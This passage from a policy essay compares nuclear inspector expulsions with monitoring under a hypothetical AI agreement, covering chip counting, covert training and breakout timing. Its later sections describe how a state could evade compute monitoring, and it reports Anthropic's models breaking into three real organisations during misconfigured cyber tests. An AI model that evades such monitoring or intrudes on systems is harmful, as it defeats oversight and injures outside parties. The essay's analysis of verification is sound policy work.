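Iran has also had less to lose each time it restricted access. The United States had reimposed sanctions before Iran cut monitoring in 2021, and by late 2025 Iran had been bombed and the UN sanctions were back. Governments that have already used most of their penalties should expect to learn less from the next refusal. Higher penalties could make an expulsion more informative, but they would also give a state planning a breakout another reason to keep its inspectors and work in secret.

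### Signs that sharpen the inference

A state's other actions around the time of an expulsion often reveal more about its intent than the expulsion itself. An action is a useful sign if a state preparing a breakout would be much more likely to take it than a state that is bargaining, protesting or afraid. If an expulsion has raised the chance of a breakout to 22 per cent, and the state then does something three times as likely in a breakout as in any other kind of expulsion, the chance rises to about 45 per cent. This holds only if the new sign is independent evidence. A second angry statement about the same sanctions, for example, would not count.

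Unsealing bomb material is a strong sign of intent to build a weapon when a state has no convincing civilian use for the material. North Korea's need for electricity did not explain why it unsealed its spent fuel in 2002. Iran, by contrast, let inspectors continue measuring its enriched uranium after it removed 27 surveillance cameras in June 2022.

How much a restarted plant reveals about intent depends on what it makes. Iran resumed enriching uranium at a declared plant in January 2006, and American intelligence agencies judged the following year that its weapons programme was probably still halted. Enrichment can supply fuel for power stations, but North Korea had a much weaker civilian case for reprocessing.

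Notice of withdrawal from the NPT is alarming but can still be a bargaining move. It looks like the clearest declaration of intent, because a state that leaves also gives up its promise not to build a bomb. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, which it did first in 1993 and again in 2003. The first announcement led to a nuclear freeze and the second to a bomb.

Breakout time is not evidence of intent. The Arms Control Association (2024) points out that calculations of it "do not take intent into account". If two states expel their inspectors, the one that could break out in a week is more dangerous than the one that needs a year, but its shorter breakout time does not show that it has decided to build a bomb.

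Secret preparation can reveal more about intent than a public threat, since a government cannot gain bargaining power from work that nobody knows about. If the reports of maintenance at North Korea's reprocessing plant in 2002 were correct, that work was stronger evidence of intent than the country's angry letters. Secrecy reveals less when a state fears being bombed, as Iran does, because it then has reason to hide even material it does not plan to use.

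Outsiders can also test a state's explanation by offering a check that addresses its stated concern, as ElBaradei did when he offered to let North Korea run its reactor under inspection. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in January 2026 that inspections of bombed sites needed a special procedure because of safety and environmental risks, according to Iran Front Page's *Iran Says IAEA Has Not Issued Inspection Guidelines For Attacked Nuclear Sites*. The next month, the IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design in Tehran, which would have avoided those risks, but Iran did not accept the offer.

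## Whether the warning leaves time to act

A government can correctly recognize an expulsion as a sign of breakout and still fail to stop it, if the other state can get material for a bomb before anyone can act. Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter, American strategists who had worked at the RAND Corporation, thought in the 1970s that the rules of nuclear trade made this likely. They argued that inspections protect other countries only if the warning comes while a state is still far from having a bomb.

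### The case that warning comes too late

Albert Wohlstetter argued in a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), that many countries could soon come "within hours of a bomb" without plainly breaking their promises. A state could hold separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a civilian purpose while it designed a bomb and tested its non-nuclear parts, and inspectors might have nothing to report until the last step.

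Wohlstetter thought a country with separated plutonium in a laboratory could keep every agreement it had signed and still be closer to a usable weapon than the United States was in the spring of 1947. American plutonium bombs were then stored in pieces in crates. Workers had to glue the explosives together by hand, and a skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one bomb. The United States had no skilled teams, yet everyone regarded it as a nuclear power.

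He also accused Washington of inconsistency. It opposed the sale of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Taiwan, but between 1968 and 1976 it had exported 104 kg of separated plutonium to Japan and 349 kg to West Germany for research. At the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kg per bomb, that was enough for 13 bombs in Japan and 43 in West Germany.

Henry Sokolski, who runs a research centre on nuclear proliferation in Washington, restated the argument in 2009. In his reading of the Wohlstetters, no inspection system can give timely warning at a plant that makes or handles bomb material, so such plants are safe only in countries that already have nuclear weapons. He said it was "not feasible" to limit Iran's enrichment so that inspectors could safeguard it.

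Cochran argued that if a state can turn metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, as the IAEA estimates, there is too little time for the agency's staff to write a report for the Board of Governors or for the Board to inform the Security Council, let alone for diplomats to change the state's mind. By his figures, a plant with 1,084 centrifuges of a common Pakistani type would need a year to make one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium, but only about 60 days if it started with ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent and accepted more waste. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should have no enrichment or reprocessing plants of any size.

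These calculations are hard to fault for a state that has already stockpiled bomb material. But they measure what a state could do, and Japan and West Germany did not build bombs with the material they received. The Wohlstetters would answer that a government can change its mind much faster than other countries can respond. That is true, but their remedy divides the world into states that may enrich uranium and states that may not, and many of the states denied enrichment regard it as their right under Article IV of the NPT. The Wohlstetters denied that the article covers every technology with a civilian use. Governments have never resolved this dispute, and in 2015 they tried a compromise with Iran.

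### The case for a one-year breakout time

Supporters of the JCPOA claimed that the deal would make a breakout slow and visible enough for others to respond, not that inspectors could physically stop Iran. Jon Wolfsthal, the former White House official, had explained the one-year figure in this way. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, described the deal's main objective in much the same way in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018), and expected it to be met as long as all parties kept to the deal.

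The limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium helps explain the one-year breakout estimate. Iran could keep 300 kg of gas, which contains only about 200 kg of uranium. By Cochran's figures, one bomb takes between 620 and 1,140 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent. Iran would therefore have had to start mostly from natural uranium, using the limited number of centrifuges the deal allowed.

If inspectors needed one month to confirm a breakout, governments spent two more debating a response, and sanctions or a military build-up took another six, the whole process would take nine months. A breakout time of 12 months would leave three months to spare. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months, so the same response would have come at least six months too late.

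Critics objected that the year applied only to the declared plants, and that part of it would pass before anyone noticed a hidden one. They also objected that the limits were temporary. Goldschmidt had "little doubt" that by about 2030 Iran would be able to make more than one weapon within a few months. In March 2014 he had privately urged the State Department to ask Iran to accept safeguards that would remain in force if it withdrew from the NPT, and to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests. The deal included neither requirement.

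The political quarrel that followed the American withdrawal in 2018 ended the one-year margin. The margin was designed for a sudden dash to the bomb, and it gave little protection against gradual steps, none of which seemed to justify an emergency response. Iran never attempted a dash while the margin lasted, so nobody knows whether a year would have been enough to stop one.

### How long the responses took

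The table gives the time from the end of access to each later event. It leaves out North Korea in 2008, when access returned after three weeks, and in 2009, when the country already had nuclear weapons.

| End of access | Formal finding | New UN sanctions | Use of force | Forbidden capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 31 October 1998 | 4 days | None; the sanctions of 1990 still applied | 46 days | Never |
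| North Korea, 27 December 2002 | 47 days | 3 years 9 months | None | About 9 weeks to one bomb's worth of plutonium, by its own account |
| Iran, 23 February 2021 | 15 months to a censure, 4 years 4 months to a finding of breach | 4 years 7 months | 4 years 4 months | Not known to have been reached |
| Iran, 13 June 2025 | The day before | 107 days | The same day | Unknown |

Several entries match only loosely. Iraq's "finding" was Butler's report that he could no longer give any assurance, and the findings against Iran concerned old uranium traces, not the missing cameras. In June 2025, access ended because of the attack. That September, the UN restored old sanctions under a procedure agreed ten years earlier.

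The speed of the response had little to do with how close the state was to a bomb. Bombing began within seven weeks in Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons programme. North Korea was the most urgent case, but the Security Council took 103 days to meet, on 9 April. If North Korea's account is true, it had separated enough plutonium for one bomb about six weeks before that meeting. Sanctions adopted at the meeting could not have undone this, but the Council could still have tried to stop the second half of the separation work.

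If breakout had taken a year, about 37 weeks would have remained after the same meeting for pressure to work. But the Council did not agree on sanctions for another three and a half years, so the extra time would have helped only if governments had been willing to act sooner.

### Late warnings and unused warnings

Some warnings came too late. Other governments learned of North Korea's centrifuge hall in 2010, when it was finished and North Korea chose to show it. If Iraq had gone ahead in 1991 with its plan to divert its safeguarded uranium, inspectors might not have found out until their next visit. More determined diplomacy could not have made up for this lack of information.

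In other cases the information arrived in time, but governments chose to delay. When North Korea refused a special inspection in February 1993, the IAEA's Board deliberately avoided the term "non-compliance", according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025), because a finding of non-compliance would have obliged it to go to the Security Council. The Board made that finding on 1 April, after North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. Goldschmidt counts 13 years from the first referral to the first resolution that condemned North Korea, and he considers China's opposition to sanctions the main reason. China feared that a North Korean collapse would send it hundreds of thousands of refugees and put an American ally on its border. China's opposition explains much of the delay, but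 in early 2003 the United States was not asking for sanctions either.

The Board had an even earlier warning about Iran. In February 2003, inspectors found a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz that was ready to start. In September the Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment, but its resolutions are not legally binding, and the Security Council did not adopt a binding one until December 2006. Goldschmidt points out that in November 2003 Iran had no working centrifuge plant or plant to turn uranium into gas, and had not begun to build its heavy-water reactor. He thinks that by early 2006 nobody could have made Iran return to that position.

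Christopher Ford's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (2009) blames the delay on ElBaradei, on Iran's friends among the non-aligned countries, and on European diplomats who resented the invasion of Iraq. Ford attended the Board's meetings as an American official, so he knows the events well but was also involved in the dispute. American intelligence agencies later judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, while the Board was still arguing. The delay made Iran's enrichment programme much harder to reverse, but there is no good evidence that it gave Iran a bomb.

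Governments can also have a warning and fail to recognise it. In her study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter found that American analysts had the relevant signals in 1941 but could not pick them out from a mass of irrelevant ones. An expulsion is easy to notice, but North Korea's came during a dispute over oil and uranium, as war in Iraq approached, and officials who expected blackmail interpreted it that way.

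### How early warning can lead to war

Other states could use the time between the warning and a breakout to attack. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explain that a commitment problem can lead a state to start a war it would prefer to avoid. A rising state may sincerely offer concessions today, but it cannot bind itself not to take them back once it is stronger.

Suppose two states divide something worth 100 in each of two periods. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only 30 per cent next period, once B has the bomb. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and a war now settles the division in both periods.

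If A attacks now, it can expect:

0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150

If A waits, it can get at most the full 100 today. Next period B could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will leave A no more than 40. Waiting is therefore worth at most 140 to A, less than it expects from a war now, so A attacks. A deal that gave A 160 over the two periods and B 40 would be better for both, since B can expect only 30 from a war now. But A would need at least 60 of that in the second period, when B would have no reason to give it more than 40. If the bomb reduced A's chance of winning only to 50 per cent, waiting could be worth 160, enough for A to choose peace.

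In this example A knows that B will get the bomb. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) assumes instead that B decides whether to invest in weapons and that A may not see the decision. The investment takes time to pay off, as David Lake stressed in a reply on Duck of Minerva, so A has time to strike. If A can see everything, the model predicts peace, because B knows that A would attack if it tried to arm, and so does not try. If B can hide its work, it may be tempted to present A with a finished bomb. A knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

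In the model, inspectors reassure A as well as restraining B, so expelling them is dangerous even if B has no plan to build a weapon, because A can no longer verify that. Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the Iraq war of 2003, which they explain as a rational response to uncertainty. The political scientist William Spaniel objects, on the same blog, that Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the war, so imperfect information cannot explain it, at least if each government is treated as a single rational actor. Another difficulty is that the United States attacked when inspectors had been back in Iraq for almost four months and uncertainty about nuclear weapons was falling.

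*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a nuclear programme over time. One state invests in a bomb and makes progress partly by luck, while the other sees its efforts and progress imperfectly. If the first state gets the bomb, the two sides settle peacefully on terms that reflect the new balance of power, much as A accepts 40 in the example. Without a deal to stop the programme, the observing state watches and attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. It may be surprised by a bomb, go through repeated crises over suspected progress, or fight a "mistaken" war against a programme less advanced than it thought. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012) introduces an earlier version of the model, in which much of the variation over time comes from chance in when the programme advances and when the other side finds out.

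A state can sensibly delay an attack until the last moment only if it can tell when that moment has come. Without inspectors, it must either attack earlier than it would like or run a greater risk of a surprise. This is an inference from the model, and Iran fits it only in part. For three years before Israel attacked, Iran's breakout time was about a week, although other governments believed that it would still need months to turn the material into a weapon.

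In related work on negotiated deals, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to agree to stop a programme either early, when it is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and only the threat of immediate conflict can enforce it. A state that expects a better offer later will therefore refuse an early deal and continue its programme. Bas and Coe also find that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would follow without one. North Korea in 2003 is consistent with this. The United States was not prepared to attack, the two sides reached no deal, and North Korea built a bomb. But a single case is weak support, and American officials had other reasons to refuse a deal.

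Uncertainty can make war more or less likely. In *Known Unknowns*, the danger comes from not knowing whether the other side is arming. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states do not know how far the balance of power will shift and must estimate it from past and present capabilities. This model still produces wars, but fewer than models in which states foresee the shift exactly. When inspectors are expelled, a rival government may face both kinds of uncertainty at once, so theory alone is not enough to predict whether it will attack.

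Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are not rare. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten, well before the 2025 attacks on Iran. Many of the targets were under IAEA safeguards at the time.

### Proposals for an automatic response

If governments lose most of their time to arguing, they could try to settle the argument beforehand. In *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2006), Goldschmidt called on the Security Council to adopt a standing resolution that would apply to any state the IAEA found in non-compliance. He has since developed two versions of it.

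The version for non-compliance would apply once the IAEA found a state in non-compliance. At the agency's request, the Council would automatically require the state to grant inspectors wider access for a time, suspend its fuel-cycle work, and accept safeguards on each plant that would remain in force even if the state left the NPT. If the state had not complied within 60 days, the Council would meet immediately to adopt sanctions. The permanent members could still veto any particular sanctions.

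The version for withdrawal would declare in advance that any notice of leaving the NPT is a threat to international peace. The Council would meet immediately and decide on measures to apply from the day the withdrawal took effect. Each permanent member would also state that it did not intend to veto sanctions if it were the only one opposed. This promise would not be legally binding.

Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, proposed a much harsher response. Under his plan, which Ford quotes, a state that refused to correct a breach would face a demand in week 1, a trade embargo in week 3, an end to commercial flights in week 5, a blockade in week 7 and military action in week 9.

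None of these schedules would have been fast enough to stop North Korea from obtaining its first bomb's worth of plutonium in 2003 if they had started with the events of that winter.

| Proposal | Trigger | Result | Time after the expulsion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramberg's plan | Board's finding of 12 February | Trade embargo, then military action | 61 days, then 103 days |
| Goldschmidt on non-compliance | The same finding | Council meets to adopt sanctions | At least 107 days |
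| Goldschmidt on withdrawal | Notice of 10 January | Sanctions begin when the usual notice period ends | 104 days |

By its own account, North Korea had enough plutonium for one bomb after about 63 days and had reprocessed about half of its fuel by day 103. Only Ramberg's embargo would have begun before North Korea had enough for one bomb, and only two days before. Even that estimate is too optimistic, because he would first have given the country time to correct the breach.

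A standing resolution might still have worked as a deterrent. In 2002 North Korea could reasonably hope that China would protect it and that Washington would be busy elsewhere. It would have had less reason to hope if the Council had been bound to act. If such a resolution had existed in 1993, that April's finding would have triggered it almost ten years before the expulsion.

Ford, a lawyer, could not find a persuasive reason why the Council should be unable to bind states in advance. It has already adopted general rules, such as Resolution 1540 of 2004, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), which obliges all states not to help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But that resolution does not punish a particular state whenever another body finds a breach.

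Ford thought the main obstacle was the veto. The Council can normally act only if none of the five permanent members objects, but all five would have to agree to stop an automatic penalty, so the decision would in effect pass to the IAEA's Board. He saw no reason why Russia and China would give up the power to protect a state such as Iran. He also doubted that the Board, which had taken about three years just to report Iran, would do better with more power. The objection about the veto applies fully to Ramberg's plan but less to Goldschmidt's later proposals, which leave the veto over sanctions in place. Ford supported the modest parts, such as wider inspection rights, but doubted they would be adopted.

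An automatic penalty could also make the Board slower. Its members already hesitate to refer cases to the Security Council when referral would only start a debate, and they would probably hesitate longer if it triggered an embargo. In 1993 the Board avoided a word because using it would have sent the case to the Council, and after finding Iran in breach in June 2025 it postponed the referral three times.

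Ford also worries about what counts as correcting a breach. Iran had often let inspectors into secret sites after others exposed them. If that were enough to stop the penalties, a state could hide its work, declare only what others found and keep the rest.

The permanent members of the UN Security Council did accept one automatic penalty, the procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. It took only a month, and Russia and China could not block it. But it applied only to Iran, which had accepted it as part of the deal, and it revived sanctions the Council had already approved. It did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites.

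The Security Council has only given advice on withdrawal from the NPT. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, it urged exporters to require that safeguards on their goods continue after a buyer ends its safeguards agreement. Goldschmidt notes that this is not legally binding and does not cover plants and material a state has produced itself. He returned to the subject in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (Goldschmidt, 2020), published in the month that Iran's foreign minister threatened to leave the treaty. After Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, an article published by the Atlantic Council again called for a binding resolution on withdrawal. If Iran's parliament passed one of the bills now before it and the government gave notice, Iran's safeguards agreement would lapse with its membership, and Russia or China could still veto any new penalty.

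## What the removal of observers would show under an AI agreement

No government has announced that it lets foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories, so there are no known expulsions to study. The United States and China have an official dialogue on AI, but in 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that Washington use it to "prepare verification measures". What an expulsion would reveal depends on what the inspectors had been able to watch, and so far their access has been described only in proposals.

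In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. These commitments are voluntary, so a company could remove the evaluators without breaking a treaty, and the evaluators would have no right to search the rest of the country for hidden chips. A rival government would also have to trust evaluators it had not chosen.

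Inspections between states place a rival government's own people at the site. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned missile. If the Soviet Union had sent them home, the United States would have known exactly which check it had lost.

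### Three proposals for monitoring AI

The main proposals all start by counting the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that these chips are easier to monitor than the data, algorithms and electricity that training also takes. Data and algorithms take up very little space and electricity has many other uses, whereas high-end AI chips have few other uses and thousands of them fill a large building.

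*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that is the strictest of the proposals. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, and fear that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

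Under the draft agreement, a new technical body would coordinate inspections, and the United States and China would also check compliance themselves. If the body could not tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm they stayed off. A state would have 24 hours to open a suspected site to a "challenge inspection", and in the meantime other parties could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes.

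The voting rule is a serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the unanimous agreement of an executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting a party act alone on "credible evidence" of a violation, but such evidence is harder to collect without an inspection.

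Baker and colleagues do not say who should inspect, though it could be a rival government or a third party like the IAEA. They want to account for all large-scale use of compute (the chips and data centres behind AI), meaning any use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. The owner would declare what its chips had done. Inspectors would check that the declared work was real and permitted, that the chips had done no other large jobs, and that no large group of chips was missing from the declaration.

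They propose six ways of checking, each of which could in principle cover the whole task:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The last three methods could begin with little preparation, though their success depends on how well people keep secrets. Owners could probably evade the technical methods until researchers improve them.

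Baker and colleagues suggest that if a state refuses to cooperate, others could presume it has broken the rules. They cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, but it is weaker than it seems because the IAEA's Board has often delayed declaring a refusal to be non-compliance. For ambiguous findings, they describe escalating responses: a request for clarification, closer investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties.

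Plan A, published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time without fearing that the other was racing ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centres, and each could send auditors to the other's centres.

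The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be a large number. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and 1.5 per cent of those is 22,500 to 30,000 chips. The missing chips would be useful for a breakout only if one state could secretly gather many of them. Plan A's main protection against a state abandoning the deal is to keep each side's newest computers on territory the other can reach, so a state that left would risk losing its own.

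Inspectors could already count chips and install cameras if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Checking what the chips are doing is harder, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that it could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for Plan A will take one or two years, but its author has recommended grants to groups developing it and may be optimistic.

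### What would count as an AI breakout

Under an AI agreement, breakout would mean training a model beyond the agreed limit. A state could do this openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting a large training run in a known data centre. It could also do so covertly, by using a hidden data centre, spreading the work over many small clusters, or disguising the run as permitted work while inspectors were still present.

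The table compares the steps of a nuclear and an AI breakout.

| Step | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the equipment | Centrifuges, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant | Thousands of AI chips, linked by fast cables |
| Obtain the inputs | Uranium or spent fuel | Data, algorithms and electricity |
| Cross the limit | Enrich or separate material for a bomb | Train beyond the permitted number of operations |
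| Keep the product | Kilograms of metal | Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Use it | Build and deliver a weapon | Run the weights on chips |

Crossing the training limit is weaker evidence of danger than making bomb material. A country with 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium has most of what it needs for a bomb, whereas a model trained slightly beyond the limit may be harmless. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Under their draft, other states would assume that any unauthorised training beyond the limits was meant to create superintelligence. Governments would then not have to argue about motives, but they would still have to find the training.

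A limit on training may also miss some of the danger. If a permitted model can do AI research, a state could make dangerous progress by running many copies of it, without a large training run. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that just running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but they warned that monitoring would become harder if that changed. IFP reports that by July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies were asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

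### What outsiders could still see

Large data centres would remain visible after inspectors left. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Other governments would therefore still have a good idea of where most of the declared chips were, at least at first.

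Satellites cannot show what those chips are doing. A data centre running a finished model for millions of customers may look much like one training a forbidden model. With the algorithms of 2025, training needed far faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could enforce the limit by requiring slow cables. After the inspectors left, the owner could install faster cables indoors, which would be as hard to see from above as reconnected cascades in an enrichment plant.

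Nuclear accounting methods would work well for chips, which inspectors can count one by one like fuel assemblies at a reactor. Computing time is harder to account for, because inspectors would have to estimate the chips' work from power use and other measurements, then compare it with the owner's declarations. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1 per cent would equal the work of 1,000 chips. If, as estimated, 16 chips need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, 1,000 could do it in about 12 days. Inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

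Accounting does not work at all for model weights, because anyone with access can copy them and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and Baker and colleagues put the price of a drive that size at $90. Inspectors at Votkinsk could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but such checks would not stop someone from carrying a drive out in a pocket or sending the file over a network.

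Inspectors who returned after an expulsion could recount the chips, but they would depend on the owner's logs for the period they missed, as they would at a nuclear plant. A model trained in that period would be easy to hide, as North Korea's separated plutonium was, but unlike plutonium it could be copied, so inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

### No agreed significant quantity

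Critics dispute the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium for one bomb, but they and the IAEA are arguing about the same physics. No comparable figure exists for AI, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The proposals differ widely even on what to monitor. By the same estimate, 2,000 H100s working for three months could do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues would count that as large-scale use, while Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether at one-fifteenth of that amount.

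Better algorithms would also keep lowering any figure that governments agreed on. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

Sixteen H100s, too few to be monitored under the draft, could train the model in about nine days. It is as if the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen from 8 kg to 100 g in four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

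Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient and let the technical body lower the limits quickly. This ban may be the hardest part of the draft to verify, since a few people with ordinary computers can start work on a new algorithm. If the ban failed, governments could lose their ability to detect a breakout even with every inspector still in place.

States would also start with models that already exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 in mid-2025, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Under their draft, people could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Starting from a trained model is a little like starting from enriched uranium, because most of the work is already done.

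### Innocent reasons to remove observers

Fear of espionage would probably be the most common reason to remove observers. An inspector at an enrichment plant may learn secrets but cannot take the uranium. In an AI laboratory, the most valuable things are weights, code and training data, which a spy could copy. Baker and colleagues warn that a monitoring device could contain hidden tools for spying or sabotage. Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can expose too much therefore applies especially to AI.

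The draft treaty only partly addresses this fear. Inspectors could not remove data from a site, and governments would have no right to models they had not trained. But the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. A third country with its own AI industry might hesitate to host inspectors who reported to its two strongest competitors, much as Iran objects that reports on its uranium would reach the governments that bombed it.

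Companies would also have commercial reasons to object, because the draft would require them to show inspectors all their code and data before starting a medium-sized training run. These could include private medical records or methods that would be very valuable to competitors. Military and intelligence agencies would object even more strongly, so the draft allows less foreign access at sensitive sites. A state could then reduce monitoring in steps by claiming, perhaps truthfully, that more and more of its data centres were sensitive.

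A security incident can also lead an organisation to stop outside testing. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities in July 2026. At the end of that month it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The external tests have since resumed. Someone who knew only about the halt might have suspected the company of hiding something. But Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and a company racing towards a forbidden capability would be unlikely to do that. The parallel with an expulsion is limited, because Anthropic was not bound by a treaty and explained its decision publicly, whereas a government might prefer to keep such a failure secret.

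An expulsion would probably be weaker evidence of a breakout under an early AI agreement than under nuclear safeguards, because a state would have so many other reasons to end access. Nobody has the experience to measure the difference, but it would shrink if monitoring exposed less. Baker and colleagues describe secure computers that could test a model and report only whether it passed. If both sides trusted these computers, a state could not easily claim that it had removed them to protect its secrets. Plan A would go further and make AI research public, which would weaken the excuse of trade secrets, though laboratories would still have to guard their models' weights.

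Presuming that every refusal is a violation would make an expulsion riskier for the state and so more informative. A state worried only about spies would have a strong reason to negotiate for different inspectors or a less intrusive device instead. But other governments might punish, or even attack, a state that had really suffered a security breach.

### Testing a state's explanation

Other governments could ask a state that expelled its inspectors to switch off its largest data centres until they returned. A state that feared spies could agree, but one using those data centres for a forbidden training run would have to stop the run to comply. Satellites with heat sensors could help show whether the state had complied. Baker and colleagues include such a pause in their ladder of responses, but warn that it could be very expensive. The same chips may serve hospitals, banks and millions of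 other users, so an innocent state might refuse too. A pause would also not stop work at a hidden site.

A better offer might let the state keep running only the services that customers visibly use, and require it to shut down the clusters best suited to training. Outsiders would find this harder to confirm, but a state with nothing to hide would have less reason to refuse. If it rejected even that while trucks were removing chips from declared sites, the evidence of a breakout would be much stronger than it was from the expulsion alone.

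People may be the best remaining source of information. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if many of them disappeared into a government project. Some researchers might also be alarmed by what they were building, and the draft would require other parties to offer them and their families asylum if they reported it.

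## How much time an AI breakout would leave

Analysts cannot calculate a breakout time for AI as they do for nuclear programmes, because there is no agreed figure for how much training is dangerous. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, instead compares one country with another. He asks how long a country that had paused AI development could wait before a secretly advancing rival caught up. He presents the result as a test that the AI Futures Project's Plan A must pass, and takes several of his starting figures from that group.

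### A paused leader and a secret follower

In Gan's example, two countries agree to a 36-month pause, during which they stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. The leader's AI has just become able to do the work of machine learning engineers, and the follower is six months behind. Gan puts capability on a scale from 0, the leader's level, to 1, at which AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would cover the first half of the scale in about 15 months and the second half in about 3, because better models speed up research.

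Now suppose the follower secretly resumes development. It makes progress in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The follower's progress comes partly from its own research, which depends on its compute and on how much its models can help. The rest comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a share δ of the gap, 10.6 per cent in Gan's example, and at first it supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

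A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows how much copying matters:

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, u is 4 and catching up takes twice as long as the lag. If the follower copies almost nothing, u is close to 0 and catching up takes about as long as the lag.

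The leader responds by restarting its own programme. Unless the pause was about to end anyway, it is still ahead when it restarts only if

time to detect + time to respond < catch-up time

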